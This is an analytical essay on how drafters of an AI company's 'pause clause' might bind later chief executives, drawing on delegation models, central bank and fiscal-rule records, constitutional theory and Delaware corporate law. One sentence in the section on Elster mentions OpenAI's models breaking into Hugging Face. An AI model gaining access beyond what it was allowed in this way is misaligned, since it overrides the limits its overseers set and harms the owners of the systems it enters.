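A better test justifies tolerating more distortion, but even a perfect test would not justify trusting a successor who explained away three in five alarms. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model were more than about 93 instead of 40, the absence of an alarm from the 80 percent test would not be enough to justify release, so nobody could use that test to do better than a fixed pause.

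The drafters could instead require a pause whenever the test sounds an alarm and allow release otherwise. This also loses only 3.8 and, as on Ulysses' ship, nobody has to trust the later chooser's judgement. But the drafters must name the test in advance, perhaps years before anyone knows which abilities matter. If the test they name turns out to measure a harmless skill, and sounds an alarm for 38 percent of models whether they are dangerous or not, the rule would lose 10.1 on average, which is worse than pausing every time.

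Such a rule also prevents the successor from using anything she has learned about the test. Even if she could recognise every false alarm, she would do better than the rule only by wrongly dismissing fewer than about 15 percent of the true ones. One dangerous release does as much harm as four needless pauses, so a fairly small bias can outweigh a lot of expertise. The drafters therefore have to estimate both how much their successor will have learned and how far her judgement will be distorted. They cannot get either figure from the arithmetic, and the best evidence for both is how AI leaders have behaved when a pause would have been expensive.

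## How much discretion to leave someone better informed but biased

A successor may need binding even if she reasons perfectly and wants exactly what the drafters wanted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how this can happen in economic policy. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people believed it would never pay for dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses are standing, the government will do better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. The government makes the best available decision each time, yet ends up worse off than if a law had banned building there.

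The government in this example is far-sighted and well informed, but by the time it decides about the dams, people have already chosen where to live based on what they expect it to do, and it can no longer influence their choice. Milton Friedman had argued for fixed rules in 1948 because he thought policymakers knew too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Appointing someone better informed would answer Friedman's argument, but not Kydland and Prescott's.

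Something similar could happen at an AI company. Suppose a data center will pay for itself only if the company keeps training larger models. Investors who expected a pause would not finance it, but they will if they expect that no chief executive would leave it idle once it is built. A pause that would have been cheap before construction then becomes ruinous. A pause clause could prevent this if investors believed in it, but one that the company's leaders can rewrite at will would hardly affect what investors do.

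The government in the flood plain example loses nothing by giving up its discretion, because nobody learns anything important after the houses go up. But a new chief executive learns things that the company can't benefit from if the drafters forbid her to act on them.

### The delegation model

Economists study this trade-off as a delegation problem. In Bengt Holmström's 1977 model, a principal hands a decision to an agent who knows more but has somewhat different preferences. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave well and can only choose which decisions to allow. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates the simplest version of the model, which also describes a pause clause once its terms are relabeled.

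Let θ be the safe pace of development, on a scale from 0 (a complete halt) to 1 (full speed). The drafters know only that every value is equally likely. The successor will learn θ, but she prefers a pace of θ + b, where b is her bias. The drafters' loss is the square of the distance between the actual pace and θ, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

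If the drafters leave the successor free, she always goes too fast by b, and the loss is b². If they fix the pace in advance, their best choice is 1/2, the middle of the range, and the loss averaged over all values of θ is 1/12, or about 0.083.

They could also set a ceiling, c, and leave her free below it. She then chooses θ + b when that is under the ceiling and c when it isn't. The average loss is:

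b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The first term covers values of θ below c − b, where she does as she likes. The second covers higher values, where the ceiling stops her. Raising the ceiling slightly changes the loss at a rate of b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With the ceiling at that level, the average loss is:

b² − 4b³/3

With a ceiling of 1 − b, the successor goes as fast as the clause allows whenever θ is above 1 − 2b. A drafter who saw her at the ceiling could infer only that θ was between 1 − 2b and 1, and would therefore want a pace at the midpoint, 1 − b, which is the ceiling already set. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the same condition for a wider class of cases.

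| Successor's bias | Best ceiling | Loss with full discretion | Loss with a fixed pace of 1/2 | Loss with the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, the ceiling makes little difference, and fixing the pace would produce about eight times the loss of leaving the successor free. With a bias of 0.3, freedom and a fixed pace are almost equally bad, and drafters who considered only those two options would miss a ceiling that cuts the loss by about a third. At 0.5, the successor would always go up to the ceiling, so the ceiling amounts to a fixed pace. For any larger bias, the drafters should fix the pace at 1/2.

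A ceiling on the pace is enough because the successor errs only by going too fast. Even when she chooses to go slowly, the safe pace is slower still, so the drafters have no reason to want her to go faster. A minimum pace would only stop her from slowing down when the danger was greatest. With a bias of 0.3, however, the safe pace is above the ceiling of 0.7 in three cases out of ten, and the company then has to go slower than it safely could, even though its chief executive knows that a faster pace would be safe.

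How tight the limit should be also depends on how much the successor will learn. Suppose a model fails a test, and everyone can now tell that θ is between 0 and 0.2, so the successor has much less left to find out. With a bias of 0.1, the drafters would have given her almost complete freedom before the test. Now they would give her none and fix the pace at 0.1, close to a halt. If the test may have picked up a harmless skill, the range narrows much less, and there is again a case for some discretion.

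The best limit is sometimes more complex than a ceiling. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that allowing an unbroken range of decisions is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Anesi and Seidmann find that if θ can take only a few values, the principal should also forbid some compromises. Their example is a jury that would rather reach some verdict than none. If it is unsure about a murder charge, it may settle for manslaughter, so judges instruct jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offense. Drafters might similarly forbid a limited release of a model with unclear test results if they expect a successor to use it to avoid deciding to stop.

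### The same answer for saving and inflation

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reached a similar result for a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend, and who will learn later how useful spending would be. If an outsider could verify that information, the person could sign a contract in advance that tied spending to it and avoid temptation altogether. If nobody else can verify it, the best plan, under a condition that many common probability distributions meet, is to set a minimum level of saving and stay free to spend the rest. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be. A locked savings account like the one in the Philippine experiment can enforce such a minimum.

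Amador and colleagues explain the result by asking what could justify each request. A tempted person who asks for a moderate sum behaves just like an untempted person with a stronger need, so the request might be reasonable. Above a certain sum, no possible need would justify the spending, so refusing it does no harm. The best savings minimum is stricter, because refusing some requests that are probably, but not certainly, the result of temptation does more good than harm overall. Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the paper's results in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*. They showed that the best contract sometimes also requires "money-burning", in which the person gives up some money altogether.

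*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a central bank that knows more than the public about the state of the economy but is tempted to stimulate it with unexpected inflation. The optimal policy is a legal cap on inflation. The bank should have less discretion as the temptation grows relative to the importance of what it knows, and none if the temptation is severe and its information is unimportant.

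These results do not independently confirm the ceiling, because the models have much in common. Each assumes that temptation pulls in a single, known direction and that the tempted party knows the facts.

### The record of central banks

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. In their model, a government can reduce unemployment only by producing more inflation than people expect. People know this and expect high inflation, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Many countries have responded by giving control of interest rates to an independent central bank. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments choose a central banker who cares more about keeping inflation low than the public does.

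Most such banks have a target and a lot of freedom in how to meet it, so their record is better evidence on Kydland and Prescott's problem than on ceilings. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, report that most recent studies of legal reforms link greater independence to lower inflation. The effect may be modest. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), a European Central Bank study found that an average reform raised credibility (how close inflation stays to its target) by 6 percent after ten years. The European Central Bank has an interest in this conclusion. *Long Run Inflation* found that reforms affect inflation much more in the long run than in the short run.

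It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the law. A country whose voters hate inflation may both protect its central bank and keep prices stable. Legal independence also rarely changes within a country, so researchers often have to compare countries that differ in many other ways. Eijffinger and de Haan add that the standard indexes of independence give some central banks strikingly different scores.

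Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied how governments choose central bank governors. They collected 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, and used news reports to identify the politically motivated ones, such as when a government forced out a governor or appointed an ally. After the announcement of a political change, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose. Forecasters also expected political appointees to respond less strongly to inflation. In countries where most changes were political, long-term inflation expectations exceeded the official target by about one percentage point. The paper found no such relationship between expectations and central banks' legal independence.

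Sorting the changes of governor took judgment, and the political ones came mostly from a handful of countries. Governments may also replace a governor because they see trouble coming, although Bolhuis and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for earlier economic trends. Still, their findings should worry anyone who plans to rely on the text of a pause clause. If investors can choose the next chief executive, they can choose someone who will find a way around the clause. The Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence* quotes Rogoff's more recent view that the letter of the law "has little meaning if political support is lacking".

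Bolhuis and colleagues also found that economic growth increased after political changes of governor, at least in the short run. A chief executive who drops a pause clause might look right for a while for the same reason. The company would get the benefits of going faster almost at once, whereas a rare disaster might take years to happen or never happen.

Central bank independence does not guarantee results. *The Fed's Most Powerful Tool Is Your Belief* (Wolfers, 2026) reports that inflation had been above the Federal Reserve's target for five years by November 2026. Yet *Are Inflation Expectations Currently Well Anchored?* (Ulate, 2026) found signs in financial markets that belief in the target had grown stronger since 2022. People seem able to trust a commitment through a long failure if they think the institution is still trying to meet it. They can also check its progress because governments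 publish inflation figures every month, whereas nobody publishes a comparable figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### The record of fiscal rules

Fiscal rules, which limit how much governments may borrow or spend, are closer to the ceiling in the model. Amador and colleagues suggest their results could justify spending caps in a constitution, since governments usually value spending more than citizens do. Halac and Yared extend this approach to economic shocks that persist from one period to the next.

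Germany's constitution limits the federal government's structural deficit, which is the deficit after allowing for booms and recessions, to 0.35 percent of national income, with an exception for emergencies (Laussel and Long, 2019, *Tying the Politicians' Hands*). Parliament used the exception for every year from 2020 to 2023, and in 2025 it amended the constitution to exempt much of defense spending. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine gave politicians information that the rule's drafters did not have in 2009, and also gave those who had always wanted to spend more a good reason to do so.

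Evidence from Italy makes it easier to isolate the effect of a rule. Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano reported in 2016 that after the national government relaxed its fiscal rules for towns with fewer than 5,000 people, those towns ran larger deficits and collected less tax than towns just above the threshold. The difference was greater where the mayor could stand for re-election. So the rules, which the mayors could not rewrite, had been restraining people with a motive to overspend. But the result does not show whether the larger deficits were mistakes, since the towns may have had good uses for the money.

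### How well the assumptions fit AI leaders

The drafters of a pause clause will not know how biased their successor will be. If they think the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best ceiling is about 0.78, slightly tighter than the 0.8 they would set for a bias they knew to be 0.2, because large biases do disproportionate harm. Laussel and Long find more generally that uncertainty about the later chooser's bias is a reason to allow less discretion, while uncertainty about the state of the world is a reason to allow more. In principle, drafters could offer successors a menu of limits and learn something about their bias from the one they picked. But Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that a single ceiling is still best if the drafters are sufficiently averse to risk.

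A clause based on a wrong estimate of the successor's bias can be worse than no clause. Suppose the drafters expect a bias of 0.3 and set the ceiling at 0.7, but the bias is only 0.1. The average loss is then 0.015, compared with 0.010 if they had left her free. If they instead expect a bias of 0.1 and set the ceiling at 0.9, but the bias is 0.3, the average loss is 0.063. That is higher than necessary, but still well below the 0.090 loss under complete freedom. Drafters who are unsure how large the bias is therefore can't assume that a stricter clause is safer.

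Drafters can be more confident about the direction of the bias. Rivals, investors and a planned share sale push a chief executive to go faster. But a company in the lead might want a slowdown to preserve its advantage, or a chief executive might have become too cautious after a frightening incident. Laussel and Long show that when a bias could go either way, the principal should set a floor as well as a ceiling. For an AI company, a floor would mean a duty to keep developing at some minimum pace, and drafters who mainly fear a catastrophe are unlikely to want one.

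Such drafters would also reject the assumption that going too slowly is as bad as going too fast. If going too fast is four times as bad, the same calculation gives a best ceiling of 1 − 2b instead of 1 − b. A successor with a bias of 0.1 would then have a ceiling of 0.8, and one with a bias above 1/3 should have no discretion.

In Holmström's model the successor knows θ exactly. A real chief executive's tests will measure it imperfectly, and how much she learns may depend on the clause. Ball and Gao study an agent who must work to learn the facts, and note that she has little to gain from doing so if she has little control over the decision. If a chief executive must pause whatever the evidence shows, she might see no point in paying for research into whether the pause is necessary. Ball and Gao find that the principal can sometimes encourage effort by forbidding the decision an uninformed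 agent would make, while allowing decisions on either side of it.

The model leaves out pay because legislatures usually can't reward or fine the officials they appoint, but a company's board can. If the board stopped tying a chief executive's bonus to release dates, for example, it might reduce her bias, which would justify allowing her more discretion.

Compliance is a more serious difficulty. The drafters in the model can observe the pace and stop the successor at the ceiling, but no single number measures the pace of AI development. If a clause limits the computing power used in training, the company can look for ways to use it more efficiently. If it limits public release, the company can keep building stronger models and using them internally. As Bengio and colleagues reported, there are still few outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks. A successor who can go faster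 without being seen will be most tempted to do so when the ceiling is tightest, so drafters who cannot arrange inspections may gain less from a strict limit than they would in the model.

Finally, the calculations treat the drafters' aims as the right standard, so any difference between what they want and what the successor wants counts as her bias. If the drafters were too fearful, θ + b could be the better pace, and a ceiling would enforce their mistake. Kydland and Prescott, like Athey and colleagues, avoid this problem by assuming a social goal that everyone shares. That assumption is reasonable for inflation, which few people want for its own sake. There is no similar agreement about how much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster medical progress, or to keep a less careful rival from taking the lead. Drafters can use the model to work out how to impose their view of that risk on successors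 who disagree, but the model doesn't establish that they are entitled to do so.

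## Constitutions and the binding of people who never agreed

A constitution binds people who had no part in writing it, including those born long after it was written. Political theorists have argued for centuries about what could justify this. They had citizens in mind, and a chief executive's position differs from a citizen's in some ways that help the drafters of a pause clause and others that hurt them.

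### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson was the American minister in Paris, where a revolutionary assembly was drafting a constitution. In a letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he argued that one generation has no right to bind another. The earth, he wrote, "belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but may not pass it on loaded with debts. He reasoned that an heir may have to pay a dead man's debts, but only because their society made that rule, and no larger society stands above one generation and the next to impose such a rule on them.

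Jefferson then calculated how long a law could last. He began with an imaginary generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. They could bind themselves only for the years they had left, which was 34 at age 21 and one at age 54. Real generations overlap, so he let a law last until most of the adults alive at its adoption had died. From a table of 23,994 deaths by the naturalist Buffon, he worked out that a society with that many births a year would always contain 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every law and every constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

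Jefferson's term is also the time it takes for adults who had no vote on a law to become the majority, because the number of adults in this society stays constant. The term gives little protection to a woman who turns 21 a year after a law passes, since she must live under it for about 18 years without having voted on it.

Jefferson was mostly thinking of debt. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from the bankers of Genoa at no interest for 19 years and more than 12 percent a year forever after, then spending the money on food and drink. He thought the next generation would owe nothing. A pause clause resembles this loan if its drafters enjoy a reputation for caution now and leave the burdens of the pause to somebody else.

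Jefferson thought the living's power to repeal a law they dislike was worth much less than an expiry date. He argued that the people cannot easily assemble, their representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery and private interests lead representatives astray.

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He wrote that the living may have a natural title to the land, but the dead improved it, and whoever benefits from the improvements takes on an obligation. A debt incurred to repel an invasion may help people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to repay it. He thought it was enough that the debts the dead left to the living did not exceed the benefits they left them.

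Madison also thought regular expiry would be dangerous. A constitution with an end date would lose the respect that comes with age, and the country might have no government when the date arrived. If ordinary laws lapsed as well, property would lose value as the deadline approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily. He answered Jefferson's point about repeal by arguing that the obstacles that stop a majority from repealing a bad law could also stop it from renewing a good one.

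Madison relied on tacit assent, which he would infer wherever people had not openly dissented. He argued that even majority rule would collapse without it, because a majority can bind a minority only if everyone once agreed to that rule, and people born later never did. This shows that any lasting society needs something like tacit assent, but not that anyone has given it. In 1748, David Hume had already compared the idea to telling a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep that he accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

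Madison nevertheless hoped that legislators would keep Jefferson's principle in view as "a salutary curb on the living generation". He wanted it to limit how far a generation bound its successors, even if it could not release those successors.

### Limits that make a government more capable

The legal theorist Stephen Holmes argues in *Can Constitutions Think?* that limits on a government can make it stronger and better informed, which is a reason successors might welcome rules they did not choose. He takes the idea partly from Machiavelli, who observed that drill and discipline turn a rabble into an army.

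Rules of royal succession, for example, stopped a king from choosing his own heir, but spared the ruling families a war each time a king died. Holmes also cites the sixteenth-century French writer Jean Bodin on parliamentary immunity. The king could not easily find out what his agents in the provinces were doing. He got people who would tell him by giving up the power to punish representatives for what they said in the assembly. A chief executive who gave up the power to dismiss staff for reporting bad test results would be making a similar bargain.

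Holmes also uses criminal procedure as an example. The right to cross-examine a witness protects the accused, but it also helps the court find out what happened. Writing during George W. Bush's presidency, which he fiercely opposed, Holmes argued that the government had lost this protection when it began acting on uncorroborated tips about terrorism. Malicious informants would probably respond by supplying more of them.

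Holmes thinks the main purpose of a constitution is to correct mistakes. People in power hate to admit their errors but are happy to expose other people's, so a good constitution gives the power to correct a decision to someone who did not make it. If this is right, suspending constitutional limits in an emergency would make sense only if rulers stopped making mistakes under pressure. A frightened public might reasonably agree to suspend the limits for a while if all they did was protect individual rights.

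These examples work best when the people under the limit also gain from it. St. John, reviewing Holmes's 1995 book *Passions and Constraint* under the same title, finds the account useful but objects that Holmes refuses to admit any necessary tension between majority rule and limits on the majority. Bodin's king gained information by restraining himself, but a majority that cannot pass a law it wants may gain nothing. Holmes's argument also counts against any clause that nobody can correct, because drafters make mistakes too.

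### Elster's change of mind

Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. By 2000, when he published *Ulysses Unbound*, he thought this mostly wrong. In the preface, he credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that nobody in politics tries to bind himself, "only to bind others". Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

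The people who bind others may not be the calm party either. Elster distinguishes three motives among the framers of a constitution, which are interest, reason and passion. Countries often write constitutions after a revolution or a lost war, when passion is strong and factions are trying to secure their positions. In May 1791, for instance, the French assembly voted at Robespierre's urging to bar all its members from the next legislature. This apparently selfless vote left a new constitution to people who had no experience of running it. The monarchy established by that constitution fell in August 1792, though the war and the king's conduct had much to do with that.

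The drafters of a pause clause could likewise be reacting to a frightening incident or trying to impress regulators. OpenAI was rewriting its framework within weeks of its models' break-in at Hugging Face, while it prepared to sell shares. It would be hard to cast that framework's drafters as Ulysses, clear-headed before the song, and their successors as Ulysses, tempted while he hears it.

### Waldron's objection

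The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that the comparison with Ulysses fails even if the framers were perfectly calm. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), the philosopher János Kis reconstructs Waldron's argument in detail and defends constitutional self-binding against it.

Waldron distinguishes self-binding from agreement on a procedure. A group that decides to settle things by majority vote will accept whatever the vote produces, whereas someone who binds himself is trying to block a particular decision. Ulysses has a good reason to do this because he knows before he reaches the island which of his two states of mind is the deranged one, and he would say the same afterwards.

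Citizens who argue about what a right requires are in a different position, because they disagree in good faith and keep disagreeing for decades. Suppose most of the framers thought that free speech covers political advertising by companies, and most voters now think it doesn't. Only the number of people on each side has changed. Waldron sees no reason to treat the framers' majority view as the community's real opinion and the later one as a lapse from it. A court that overrules the later majority therefore takes sides in an argument among citizens rather than helping the community exercise self-command.

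Waldron accepts that communities sometimes panic. But panics pass, so a compulsory delay would be enough to deal with them while leaving the final decision with the majority.

He also thinks that judges make poor substitutes for the crew. Ulysses gave his men an exact order, which they could follow without forming any opinion about the Sirens. Judges have to decide what a constitution's abstract phrases mean, so they are acting on their own views, even if the framers' wishes deserve to prevail.

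In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron applies the objection to a single person. A woman who has wavered between religious views settles on one, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. Months later she has doubts and asks for the key. If the friend refuses, the friend is choosing between two views that the woman reached by thinking, whereas someone who keeps a drunk driver's car keys is protecting the driver from a lapse. A chief executive who disputes what a test measures looks more like the woman, unless her real motive is the share sale, in which case she looks more like the driver.

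### Three replies

Holmes's own reply, as Kis reports it, starts from the claim that people cannot decide anything together until they have agreed on a procedure for deciding, and cannot use that procedure if anyone may reopen it at any time. Later generations therefore gain from inheriting a procedure that is hard to change. Waldron can accept this, because such a procedure settles how people decide and leaves them free to decide what they like.

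Kis thinks some procedures are more likely than others to reach correct decisions, and that people can recognize this even while they disagree about which decisions are correct. A voter among millions has little reason to study an issue, since her vote will almost never settle it, while a legislator has the time, the staff and a realistic chance of affecting the result. Sane citizens could therefore have good reason to bind themselves to representative government. Kis adds that Waldron's objections would otherwise apply to parliaments as well as courts, since legislators are also a small group who use their own judgment.

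Kis defends courts in a similar way. A legislator may know that a popular belief is false and still vote in line with it, because losing the seat would do more harm. Judges who don't face elections have no such incentive, and a person whose group has few votes can still bring a case. This reply requires only that holding an office can give even a decent, clear-headed person an incentive to make the wrong decision, which is the usual worry about a chief executive.

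People who disagree about outcomes often disagree about procedures too. Waldron thinks the disagreement goes "all the way down", as the philosopher Wil Waluchow quotes him in *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005). Kis also bases the case for courts on their incentives and says little about their record. Holmes himself notes that Britain protects basic liberties about as well as the United States does, without giving judges the American power to strike down legislation.

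Fallon (2008) defends judicial review without assuming that courts judge better than legislatures. If failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting it too much, it makes sense to let either courts or legislatures block a law that might violate one. The same reasoning supports an extra veto over the release of a dangerous model when a wrong release does several times as much harm as a needless pause. The argument is weaker when both kinds of error do serious harm. Too much protection for an employer's freedom of contract may hurt workers, and a needless pause may delay a medicine.

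Another reply is that some limits protect people's ability to deliberate and to change their minds later. Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, agrees that democracy cannot exist without rights, above all the right to take part in making the laws. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, discusses the political theorist Charles Beitz's argument that equal respect depends on how a society treats people as well as on how it makes decisions. Waldron answers that citizens also disagree about what counts as respectful treatment, so Beitz's argument cannot settle what a divided society should do.

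Waldron's answer is convincing for many disputes about rights, but not for all. If a majority cancels the next election, it removes the means of correcting that decision. This argument for entrenching a right weakens as the right gets further from politics, and González-Ricoy (2013) accordingly treats political and non-political rights differently in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*. Some of the argument also supports a pause clause, because a company can end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can undo a large enough catastrophe. The argument is weaker if the effects of the pause are also hard to undo, for example because a less careful rival has taken a permanent lead.

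Defenders of constitutions also point out that they can be amended. Kis thinks amendment should be difficult, but possible for a broad and lasting coalition. Even without an amendment, a legislature can revise a law that the court has struck down and pass it again, and the exchange can continue until one side persuades the other. Jefferson's complaint about repeal applies more strongly to amendment, because amendment usually needs more than a majority. In the United States, the 13 least populous states can block an amendment, although they contain less than 5 percent of the population. A rule's survival under such conditions is poor evidence that most people accept it.

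### Degrees of entrenchment

Entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary decisions are, can be slight or total.

| Form | Example | What a later majority must do to get its way |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act | Pass the law despite the attorney-general's report that it conflicts with the Act |
| Temporary override | Section 33 of Canada's constitution | Declare the override openly and renew it every five years |
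| Delay | Constitutional amendments in Sweden | Pass the change twice, with a general election in between |
| Supermajority | Article V of the US Constitution | Win two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states |
| Unamendable clause | Protection of human dignity in Germany's Basic Law | Replace the constitution |

Waldron's objection has little force against the first three arrangements, since a determined majority can still prevail. The public warning and the override make the majority admit what it is doing, and the delay gives a panic time to pass. A supermajority rule lets a minority block change, so it needs further justification, such as the danger that the majority will mistreat that minority.

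Unamendable clauses are the hardest to defend. Elster quotes Spinoza on the Persian kings, who could not repeal a law once they had established it. Spinoza was citing the Book of Daniel, in which King Darius signs a decree against praying to anyone but himself. When he realizes that Daniel's enemies proposed it as a trap, he tries to save Daniel but has to send him to the lions. The trap worked because the king could not repeal the decree. A company that could never lift a pause would be similarly vulnerable if its rivals knew this and could provoke a pause.

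A time limit does not make such a clause legitimate. Article V also prohibited any amendment before 1808 to the clause that protected the import of slaves. That term of about 20 years was close to Jefferson's 19. The clause protected slave traders and buyers against later majorities, and the people who suffered under it had no say in it.

Interpretation can loosen a rule that is hard to amend. Waluchow argues that judges should develop a charter of rights case by case, as they develop the common law, so that the text leaves room for later generations to learn. He cites Joseph Raz's argument that an old constitution gets its authority, within moral limits, from the practices of the country that lives under it, and no longer from its framers. On this argument, it matters less that the framers lack authority over the living. But this approach also gives more power to the interpreters, which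 was Waldron's complaint about judges, and a new pause clause has no long practice to give it this kind of authority.

Even a high formal threshold may not hold. *Parchment and Politics* asks what could serve as Ulysses' ropes when the constitution obstructs a popular president. The text cannot restrain the president unless other people with power insist that it be followed.

### An office inherited by strangers

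A new chief executive has a better opportunity to consent than Hume's sleeping passenger. She applied for the job, could read the pause clause first, and could have gone elsewhere. If she took the job on those terms, she cannot fairly complain that strangers imposed the clause on her. But she also accepted the rest of the framework, including any provision for revising it, so she breaks no promise by using that provision openly. Her acceptance counts for less if the clause was vague or now applies to a situation that nobody foresaw when she was hired. Requiring acceptance also does little to guard against a candidate who always meant to drop the clause, since that candidate would accept it just as readily.

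Much therefore depends on how she can change it. If she and a few allies on the board can delete the clause in an afternoon, it barely restrains her, but if nobody can ever delete it, her company is stuck with the drafters' mistakes. Requiring a delay, a large majority of the board or an outsider's agreement would fall somewhere in between, though company law limits what one board can impose on the next.

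Waldron's objection is weaker against a pause clause than against a constitution. He defends citizens' equal claim to decide matters that affect them all. A chief executive has no such claim to decide how much danger the public should face, so overruling her does not wrong her in the way that overruling a majority may wrong its members. The drafters have no mandate from the public either, but their clause is easier to justify if it protects people outside the company, who have no vote on its board, than if it protects the founders' control. An elected legislature would have a better claim than the executive or the drafters to set the acceptable level of risk.

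Madison's argument gives the successor her own reason to respect the clause. She may have inherited employees, customers and permission to operate that the company won partly by promising to pause, and it would be unfair to keep those benefits while refusing the burden that came with them. But the argument no longer supports a clause whose burdens on the company and the public have far outweighed its benefits to them.

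The board still has to judge whether her objection to the clause is a lapse or a genuine disagreement. Waldron's delay would help if she were panicking over a rival's launch, since she might see things differently in a month. But commercial pressure can last much longer than a panic, so if she still objected after the delay, that would not show she was judging the evidence fairly. Kis's attention to incentives suggests a better test, which is to give her evidence to people who understand it and gain nothing from a release. If they agree with her, the board has no reason to favour the drafters' opinion merely because it came first. If the only people who agree with her hold shares, the board has good reason to keep the clause. Such reviewers are hard to find in a small field where most experts have worked for one of the companies. They may also lean towards caution, because people would blame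 them for a disaster but hardly ever for too long a pause.

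## What company law lets one board impose on the next

Drafters who are justified in binding their successors still need a legal way to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs the powers of their directors and shareholders wherever their offices are. Delaware courts have ruled several times on whether current directors may restrict future ones. Most of the main cases arose from takeovers, in which a board wanted to limit what it or its successors could do later, and none concerned safety.

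### Six months at Quickturn

In August 1998 Mentor Graphics made a hostile bid for Quickturn, a company that sold equipment for checking chip designs. Mentor offered about 50 percent more than the market price and set out to replace the board, according to the opinion in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (FindLaw). The directors, all but one of them outsiders, thought the bid took advantage of a temporary slump.

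Quickturn already had a poison pill, which makes a takeover ruinously expensive by letting other shareholders buy stock cheaply once a hostile bidder acquires a large stake. A board can cancel the pill, so bidders try to get a friendlier board elected. Quickturn's directors therefore adopted a delayed-redemption clause, which barred a newly elected board from cancelling the pill for six months if doing so would help whoever had backed its election. They also changed the by-laws so that a meeting called by shareholders could not take place for at least 90 days. Together the two measures would have delayed Mentor's takeover by at least nine months.

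Quickturn's directors said they wanted newcomers to learn what the company was worth before selling it. They expected their successors to know less than they did, which should make binding them easier to justify than binding a chief executive who has three years of test results. But the trial court found the clause out of proportion to the threat, and the Delaware Supreme Court held it invalid whatever the threat. Under section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute, the board manages the company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise, and Quickturn's charter set no limit. New directors therefore had full power from their first day. Their fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders also required them to use their own judgment.

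The clause restricted only one power, but the court thought negotiating a sale of the company was too important to shareholders to be banned for even six months. The 90-day by-law survived because the trial court upheld it and Mentor did not appeal. It postponed the election but did not restrict the winners once they took office.

A pause clause that a board adopts as ordinary policy doesn't raise this problem, since the next board can repeal it by a simple vote. The problem arises if the clause also bars later boards from repealing it for, say, three years. A court might distinguish a pause from a sale of the company, but drafters would be unwise to rely on that, because halting work on a company's main product could matter almost as much to shareholders.

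Boards routinely commit their successors by signing contracts such as leases and loans. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court observed that a board that has decided to make bricks is less free to make bottles. A later board can usually break these contracts if it is willing to pay damages. Legal problems arise when a contract takes away the directors' judgment on something fundamental.

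### A deal with no way out

In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), the directors had bound themselves. NCS, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, was close to insolvency when it agreed to merge with Genesis. The agreement required a shareholder vote even if the directors stopped recommending the merger. Two shareholders who together held a majority of the votes had promised to approve the merger, and the directors had kept no right to withdraw from the agreement. Omnicare then offered more than twice as much. The directors changed their recommendation, but the Genesis merger would still have gone through.

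The Delaware Supreme Court voted three to two not to enforce the arrangement. The majority held that the directors should have kept a "fiduciary out", an escape clause in case new facts changed what their duty required. The dissenters replied that Genesis had insisted on certainty and had made the only firm offer NCS had. They thought the directors gained by giving up their freedom, much as Schelling's general gains by burning his bridges. Later Delaware judges have read the decision narrowly and have, for instance, upheld mergers that a majority of shareholders approved in writing soon after signing, which left no time for a better offer to arrive.

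The same disagreement would arise over a contract to pause. A rival or an insurer would give more for a promise the developer could not escape, but a court might be reluctant to enforce it once the directors had good evidence that the pause was a mistake.

### Charters and agreements with shareholders

Section 141(a) allows the charter, the company's founding document, to limit the board's powers. Changing a charter normally takes a board proposal and a majority of the shareholders' votes, and the charter can require a larger majority. A new board could not remove a pause clause from the charter by itself, but shareholders who wanted faster releases could vote with the board to remove it.

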